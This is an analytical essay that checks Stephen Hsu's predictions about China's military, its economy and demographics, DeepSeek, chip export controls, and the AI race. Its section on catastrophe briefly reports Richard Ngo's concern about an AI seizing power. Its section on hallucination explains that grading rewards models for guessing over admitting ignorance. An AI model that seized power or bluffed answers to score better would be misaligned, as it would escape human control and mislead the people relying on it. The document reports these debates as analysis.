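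Hsu was less sure that China could land an army on Taiwan, but he thought it wouldn't have to. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea import about 90 per cent of their energy and more than half of their food calories. He told Hanania that if China sank one oil tanker, no commercial ship would dare to come. Events in the Red Sea partly support him. After the Houthi attacks, most big container lines rerouted around Africa, but other ships kept sailing. Hsu said the United States could not break such a blockade without nuclear weapons, and he suspected that a president would give up Taiwan rather than risk a world war.

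Three of his supporting claims fail the kind of checking he recommends, and all three make the United States look weaker than the evidence does. He said the United States had no real hypersonic wind tunnels, but its air force has one in Maryland that runs at Mach 14. He said its recent hypersonic tests had all failed, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had successfully flown a hypersonic cruise missile in September 2021. He also said that Syria's defenders had shot down many American Tomahawk missiles, a Russian claim that the Pentagon denied.

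Hsu overrated Russia too. He told Hanania that Russia would destroy NATO's airbases and headquarters at the start of a war. Russia invaded Ukraine 23 days later and failed to ground the country's much smaller air force. In 2023, an American-made Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal, a missile that Russia had advertised as hypersonic and unstoppable.

According to its show notes, a December 2024 episode of Multipolarity discussed American competitiveness under Trump in the emerging fields of AI, weapons and genetics. In July 2025 the podcast's hosts asked Hsu about missiles versus jets, drones, China's sixth-generation fighters and whether Washington can accept a diminished status.

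### Growth, workers and research

Hsu told Hanania that his projections of Chinese growth had been largely correct for 15 or 20 years. They have looked less accurate since then. At market exchange rates, China's GDP fell from about 76 per cent of America's in 2021 to about 63 per cent in 2025. Wright thinks that China's share of the world economy probably peaked in 2021.

The ratio fell even though China officially grew faster, because prices and exchange rates also affect it. In 2024, real growth was 5.0 per cent in China and 2.8 per cent in the United States. Prices across the economy fell by about 0.7 per cent in China and rose by 2.4 per cent in America, while the yuan lost about 1.6 per cent against the dollar. The ratio therefore changed by roughly

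$$(5.0 - 2.8) + (-0.7 - 2.4) - 1.6 = -2.5\ \text{per cent}$$

Hsu prefers purchasing power parity, which values goods at similar prices in both countries. On this measure, China's economy was about a third larger than America's in 2025. Hsu argued in August 2022 that purchasing power parity is the right measure for military strength, because China makes its own weapons and pays for them in yuan. His argument is reasonable for ships and missiles, but less so for imported oil or foreign technology.

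Neither measure helps if the growth figures are wrong. *Economy*, an overview from Harvard's Fairbank Center, reports independent estimates of 2.4 to 2.8 per cent growth for 2024. If they are right, China grew no faster than the United States that year. Pettis (2023), in *Can China's Long-Term Growth Rate Exceed 2–3 Percent?*, expects growth of no more than 2 to 3 per cent for many years once China shifts from investment to consumption, unless consumption grows much faster. *Neoclassical China* compares the country with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where growth also slowed markedly after a period of rapid catch-up.

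Hsu predicted the effect of tariffs more accurately. In April 2025, just after Trump announced them, he told Alf that exports to the United States made up 2 to 3 per cent of Chinese GDP, so losing half of them would reduce GDP by 1 or 2 per cent. Hsu called this painful but not a threat to the whole economy. He also gave the pessimistic case, in which bad property loans and gloomy consumers make the damage worse. Exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but China sold more to other countries, and official growth was again 5 per cent.

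Hsu told Khan that the generation born this century is already large enough to power China's rise for 30 to 40 years, so today's very low fertility is a problem for a generation from now. He is right that low births in 2025 won't shrink the workforce until the 2040s. But births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 7.9 million in 2025, so the number of people reaching working age will start to fall sharply in the mid-2030s.

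China's workforce is also already shrinking. The country had more than 20 million births a year from 1962 to 1975, and those people are now retiring. The workers replacing them were born in the early 2000s, when there were about 16 million births a year. The official count of working-age people has been falling since 2012.

Education makes up for some of this. Chinese colleges produced about one million graduates in 2000 and more than 12 million in 2025, while many of the people now retiring never finished secondary school. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's Demographics and Growth Potential in an Age of Machine Knowledge Capital* concludes that China is aging at a good time, because machines can do more of the work. Collin Meisel, in War on the Rocks' *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (2023), expects that by mid-century decline will be very hard to avoid and China will look much like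 Japan. So Hsu's argument holds for the skills of the workforce over the next decade or two, but not for its size.

The lower number of births also undermines his estimate of talent. China had about four times as many births as the United States in the early 2000s, but only 2.2 times as many in 2025. The factor of four in his calculation will therefore fall by almost half for students who reach university in the 2040s.

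China's research has advanced faster than Hsu expected. In 2022 he told Hanania that China had reached parity in engineering and large projects, but that nobody could say when it would do so in the most creative science. In the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading science journals, China's output was about 45 per cent higher than that of the United States in 2024. The West still wins far more Nobel prizes than China, though Hsu noted that the prizes lag the research by decades.

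### The case for lasting American advantages

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues in *Unrivaled* (2018) that GDP comparisons exaggerate China's power. A country can use only what is left after it has fed, policed and cared for its people, and a poor country with a huge population has less left over. In the 19th century China had a larger economy than Britain and still lost the Opium Wars. Beckley's rough measure is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. At purchasing power parity, China's GDP is about 1.33 times America's and its GDP per person is about a third of America's, so its score is about 0.44 of America's. At market exchange rates, the score is about a tenth of America's.

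Beckley adds that the United States has oceans on two sides and many rich allies, while China has rivals along its borders. In *Danger Zone* (2022), he and Hal Brands argue that a China near its peak may be tempted to act before it declines.

Hsu partly answered this when he told Hanania that China spends only about 2 per cent of GDP on defence and could easily spend more, and that the world's factories and shipyards are there. Qing China had no such industry, so the comparison with the Opium Wars is weaker than it looks. In the blockades Hsu discusses, the United States would have to rescue its Asian allies. But he doesn't explain how China would pay for a rapidly ageing population while outbuilding the United States, and Beckley's argument depends on such costs.

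### What he wrote on the blog

In 2022, Hsu told Hanania about a prediction going back more than 20 years, but his blog began only in 2004. Some early posts contain no forecast. For example, in *Back to the future*, Hsu (2007) only recommended a survey of China's development in *The Economist*.

A post from 21 November 2010, *The China question*, is a better test. Hsu (2010) described asking perhaps 20 or 30 people in China for the worst outcome that had at least a 5 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years. Most named an economic crisis, and none mentioned Taiwan or war with America. He concluded that the "fragile China" scenario, a bubble that ends in social unrest, was "increasingly implausible". One reader objected that this showed only that the people he met were optimistic. In a reply that is evidently his, Hsu said he had allowed for such bias and might, for example, have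 lowered the chance of the nightmare scenario from 20 per cent to 10. He added that he had made no investments that relied on a confident, optimistic view of China.

China did not collapse in the following decade, so the forecast was right, and it was much more careful than his later claim to a 20-year record. He was bolder in August 2020, when he saw "huge possibilities" in China's digital currency for people in Germany or Iran who wanted to avoid American control of payments (Hsu, 2020), but the dollar still dominates international payments.

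Hsu was at first less cautious about weapons on his blog than in interviews. In 2021 posts he declared surface ships obsolete and ridiculed naval officers who hoped to save them, while to Hanania he expressed at least some doubts about an invasion. By 19 August 2022, he was writing that Chinese missiles "may be decisive" and that the technology was "probably" mature. He did not believe China planned to invade Taiwan soon, because he thought both sides preferred the status quo, but he warned that accidents can happen. More than four years later, China has not invaded.

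## Interviews on AGI and the AI race with China

In 2023, when Hsu began discussing language models on other people's podcasts, he was not sure they would get much better. By 2026 he was asking guests on his own show about a "machine God" that might emerge in San Francisco within five or ten years. His view of the race with China has changed less. In April 2025 he thought Chinese labs were probably no more than six months behind American ones. That estimate was about right for the models, but China is much further behind in computing power.

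### How far language models would go

In 2023, Hsu told Grammens that academics disagreed about the future of language models. Some saw the first signs of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. Others thought the labs had already used nearly all the available text and could not easily find ten times more. Hsu gave some weight to the second view because he understood that GPT-4 was about ten versions of the older GPT-3.5, each trained differently, with a "traffic cop" sending every question to the best one. If so, the improvement had not come from scale. He expected better models within a few years but was unsure whether they would be enormously better.

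This was too cautious. Engineers call the design he described a mixture of experts, and it is a way of scaling, because it makes a model larger without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. The experts are usually parts of a single network, and a small router picks a few of them for each word or piece of a word. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Hsu had mistaken this method for a limit on scaling, and it later helped a Chinese lab catch up. About two years after the interview, he credited GPT-5 with the main idea of a physics paper.

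His prediction about hallucination has held up better. Before GPT-4 came out, he told acquaintances at OpenAI that a model trained to predict the next word would go on inventing facts, and they told him to wait and see. By his account, GPT-4 was still right only 80 or 85 per cent of the time on hallucination tests, while a business needs 99 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to grading. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Labs could reduce the problem by changing how they score answers, without the separate database that Hsu's company sells.

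Part of Hsu's solo episode *Letter from Reykjavik* (August 2024) is about whether the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is enough for AGI. His interview with the Rational Optimist Society covers, among other topics, where AI still lags behind the smartest human scientists.

Hsu explained his test for a dangerous system in *Dreamers and Doomers*, an April 2026 Manifold conversation with Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Hsu said he used to tell Patel that a model was "just a very useful tool" as long as it could not update its own weights while working. Ngo doubted that the distinction was so clear. He said people seem to do much of their lasting learning overnight and still get a lot done in a day, so a model with a long enough working memory might manage with makeshift fixes. Hsu then conceded that labs might solve the problem in a "hacky way" within five to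 ten years.

He asked Ngo whether anyone could doubt that AI would greatly change the lives of rich, well-connected people in that time. The question was not a forecast, but it shows how far his views had moved since 2023. Ngo could imagine exceptions. For example, AI companies might keep their computing power for research that would bring benefits later, while most people's lives changed little.

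### Jobs and how people might adapt

Hsu was more confident about jobs. He told Grammens about a study of roughly 5,000 call-centre workers in which an AI assistant made people about 15 per cent more productive. He guessed that tools like his could double the gain to 30 per cent, and that a call centre would then need a third fewer people. The arithmetic gives a smaller cut. If each worker handles 30 per cent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the staff shrinks to

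$$\frac{1}{1.30} \approx 0.77$$

of its former size, a fall of 23 per cent. Hsu also said the workers in the study had used ordinary ChatGPT. In fact, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond explain in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), their assistant was a product built for customer service on top of an OpenAI model. A specialised tool had produced the 15 per cent, which weakens Hsu's reason for expecting twice as much from another one.

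Hsu expected most affected workers to keep their jobs and work alongside an AI. By April 2025 the claims were larger, at least in the show notes, where one chapter of *The difference between early and late AI adopters* is titled "AI Agents can replace 80-90% of call center calls".

Hsu worried about the Philippines, where he said call centres made up 8 per cent of GDP and the government was already alarmed. The Philippine industry was still adding jobs through at least 2025. One of SuperFocus's investors is a fund based in the country. He thought a humane society would need some form of basic income, funded by the extra productivity, for people whose skills machines had overtaken.

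Hsu also expects AI to disrupt his own profession. He told Ngo on *Manifold* that universities could change radically within five or ten years, once people can learn all they want by talking to an AI. He thinks students enrol partly to learn, partly to signal ability and partly because everyone else does. AI tutors would weaken only the first of these reasons, so universities may last longer than he suggested.

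### The risk of catastrophe

Several of his guest interviews covered the dangers of AI, but the notes list only the topics. His 2024 interview with Upstream included about four minutes on the dispute between AI safety and accelerationism. The chapters of Kaschuta's February 2025 interview include superintelligence, whether one power could dominate AI, and how humans adapt to the technology. *SuperFocus.ai's Stephen Hsu*, an undated Sunday Times interview with Danny Fortson, included about six minutes on how the AI revolution "could go very badly".

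In the interviews he filmed in 2026 for his documentary, Hsu asked Ngo to imagine that a far more advanced alien species had landed in New York. He said nobody would like having it there, whether the chance that it would crush humanity was 1 per cent or 99. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which brought both benefits and a new danger. Even an optimist, he said, should admit some small risk, and delaying it might be wise. But he objected to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, because he could not see how they got from a risk to a certainty.

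Ngo disliked the idea of a "tail risk" because it implies that life will go on as normal unless something unlikely happens. He expected almost everything to become strange. He also thought that milder warnings could lead to the wrong remedies. Some campaigners talk about bioweapons because officials understand them, but the way to stop terrorists from building them may be to concentrate power. That would make things worse if the real danger is an AI that seizes power.

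Hsu answered that he was not claiming the probability was small. He had chosen the framing for audiences such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff or Davos attendees, who would dismiss anything wilder as fantasy. His argument is persuasive because it requires people to accept so little. But delay also does harm, such as making cures arrive later, so the size of the risk matters. A risk of one in ten would justify a long delay, while one in a million might not justify any.

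He sounded more worried in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (May 2026). His guest was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic and now campaigns to slow AI down. Hsu said that superhuman AI would very likely be "a kind of alien intelligence that we won't really understand". Tallinn estimated that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training, and less than $1 billion on safety. Hsu summed this up as spending 1,000 times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. That overstates the imbalance, since much of the trillion pays for data centres and electricity that serve customers.

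Hsu also told Tallinn that the philosopher Nick Land correctly predicted in the 1990s that markets and technology would reinforce each other until they produced a superintelligence, regardless of what any one person wanted. If Land is right, a single cautious company can do little, and only outside pressure could stop the process. Tallinn pointed out that such pressure has worked before, since nobody sells human cloning even though companies could probably profit from it.

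Hsu's tone in these interviews varies with the guest. He told the safety researcher Jesse Hoogland on *Manifold* that Hoogland had given "a very defensible argument" for some risk, possibly an existential one. But when he interviewed Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc, he complained on *Manifold* that the documentary had become "very doomer-ish" and that he had let his two colleagues' pessimism overwhelm him. He then put the pessimists' case to Verdon anyway, asking what he would say to people for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Hsu is also not a neutral observer of the labs, since Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was an early investor in one of his companies, and Hsu told Ngo that he reflexively defends Altman.

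His 2015 *Nautilus* essay on smart machines was more optimistic. In it, he described AI as a search through a vast space of possible programs, a problem that took evolution billions of years to solve. He acknowledged that machines might be expected to improve faster than people because they are easier to modify, but he thought genetically enhanced people would keep up and exist alongside machine minds that were partly familiar and partly alien.

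AI has advanced much faster than human genetic enhancement, though in 2015 Hsu expected the two to advance together. He pointed out to Ngo that an enhanced embryo still has to grow up. A child born in 2026 will be 20 in 2046, long after the dates he now discusses for AI. He also described to Ngo a world that allows genetically altered people but bans machines that think better than humans.

### DeepSeek and the gap in models

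In April 2025, Hsu told Alf that DeepSeek's success had surprised Westerners mainly because they had not been reading its papers, which had described its earlier models in detail months before the January shock. He said several other large Chinese companies had since released models roughly as good as the best Western ones, and that any remaining gap was perhaps six months or less.

The release dates support him. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, a little over four months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. But public releases can make the gap look smaller than it is, because American labs often have stronger unreleased models.

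The reported cost of DeepSeek's model also needs some care. The company said that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which it priced at $2 an hour:

$$2.788 \text{ million} \times \$2 \approx \$5.6 \text{ million}$$

DeepSeek's published training cost for V3 covers the final training run but not salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Hsu's January 2025 *Manifold* episode on DeepSeek and Chinese fighter jets, *US-PRC Tech War*, has a chapter headed "30x efficient compute". Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 30.8 million chip-hours to train on similar hardware, 11 times as many as V3. The 30x figure is closer to the difference in prices, since OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1's output as DeepSeek did for R1's.

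Hsu stressed that DeepSeek did not come out of a state plan. It was not among the five or six companies Beijing had named as its AI champions. It began as a side project of High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading fund. Hsu described High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as idealistic and technically very strong. The government embraced DeepSeek only after it succeeded. Liang met the premier in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping the next month.

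### Too many physicists in finance

Alf asked whether DeepSeek vindicated China's efforts to push talented people out of finance. Hsu thought that went "a little bit too far", because Liang might have founded DeepSeek under any policy. The timing supports Hsu's view, since Liang founded the company in 2023, a year before the press reported a cap on pay in Chinese finance. The cap also applied to state-backed firms, not private ones like High-Flyer.

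Hsu agreed that America wastes talent on finance. Most people who earned physics doctorates with him in the early 1990s could not find permanent research jobs. The largest group went into quantitative finance, he said, and the next largest to Silicon Valley. During the Cold War many of them would have worked on defence. He quoted the investor Charlie Munger, who called it a disgrace that the country steers its most capable people into an elaborate gaming system. Hsu thinks engineering and science add to total wealth, while trading mostly moves it around.

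The one remedy Hsu offered was to close the carried-interest loophole, which lets fund managers pay a lower rate of tax on their share of investment profits. Trump promised to do this in 2016. It would do little for physics, because the finance jobs that physicists take generally don't benefit from the loophole. The top rate is 20 per cent on long-term gains and 37 per cent on ordinary income, but since 2018 managers have had to hold an asset for more than three years to get the lower rate. Private equity firms do that, but traders who hold positions for seconds or days generally do not. Hsu expected changes only "around the margins", because finance would still pay the most.

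DeepSeek fits his argument poorly, because finance trained the people and supplied the equipment for the kind of research Hsu wants to encourage. High-Flyer's trading profits paid for the lab, and the fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before Washington restricted them.

### Whether the chip controls backfired

Hsu and Fedasiuk debated export controls in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's breakthrough. According to The Spectator's notes, Huawei and DeepSeek had advanced despite the controls, and some people thought the controls had made China more inventive and self-reliant. The notes do not record which arguments each man made, so their positions have to come from what they said elsewhere.

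Two months later, Hsu told Alf that several Chinese labs were within six months of the leaders. If he was right, the controls had not kept China far behind. People who think the policy backfired also argue that it created demand for domestic chips. Chinese companies used to buy the best foreign chips, which left domestic makers with few customers. Once Washington cut off the supply, those companies had to buy from Huawei, and their money paid for its next generation of chips.

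Fedasiuk had studied the problem from the American government's side. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), he and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched Chinese military purchasing records and found that most of the AI chips ordered were American designs. They recommended ways to restrict the military's access to these chips. On this view, the main purpose of controls is to deny the Chinese military chips it cannot easily replace, so a good Chinese chatbot is not evidence that the controls have failed.

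Supporters of the controls can draw two further arguments from DeepSeek's history. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and Washington did not ban its sale to China until October 2023, so V3 shows what a lab could do with chips it had been able to buy legally. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the ban on advanced chips was.

Clever engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, but perhaps not for long. Roughly speaking, what a lab can train depends on its effective computing power,

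$$E = e \times C$$

where $C$ is the amount of hardware and $e$ is how efficiently the lab uses it. A lab with a tenth of the chips can match a rival if it is ten times as efficient. When it publishes its methods, the rival can adopt them, and the advantage in hardware returns. Hsu admires Chinese labs for publishing so much. He told Ngo on *Manifold* that a researcher in China who finds an important improvement gets public credit for it, while outsiders can't tell who deserves the credit for OpenAI's models. That openness may well attract talent, but it also helps American labs.

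### Models and computing power in late 2026

American officials describe a larger gap than Hsu does. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially". But in Manifold's *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou*, Lou told Hsu that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, had caused a second DeepSeek moment. In November, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places of its ranking. The best Chinese models remain some months behind, so Hsu's estimate has held up fairly well. But a six-month gap means more than it did in 2025 if models now improve faster.

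The gap in hardware is far wider, and CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* treats it as the more important one. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, so it does not give the ratio of national totals.

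Huawei has nevertheless gained an important customer in DeepSeek, which said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). Running a finished model for users is easier than training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The controls seem to have kept China short of computing power while giving Huawei a market it might not otherwise have had.

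### Whether Chinese researchers worry about AGI

Kaschuta had asked in 2025 whether Chinese researchers were free of the West's fears about AGI. A year later, after visiting leading researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, Hsu told Tallinn on *Manifold* that they were "less AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is close and will change everything. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, draws a similar contrast in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* between an American focus on superintelligence and a Chinese focus on practical uses. DeepSeek is an exception by Hsu's account, since he had told Alf that Liang's group was committed to pursuing AGI.

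Hsu thought this could change quickly. Chinese companies are used to the government telling them what to do, so he expected that once China's leaders were convinced that AI was dangerous, Beijing would find it easier than Washington to restrain its labs. His reasoning is plausible, but it overlooks that leaders who believe AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may also want to have it first, especially if they think the United States will not stop. Tallinn said that Chinese officials sound reasonable and say they are open to coordination, but that he finds it very hard to know what they really think.
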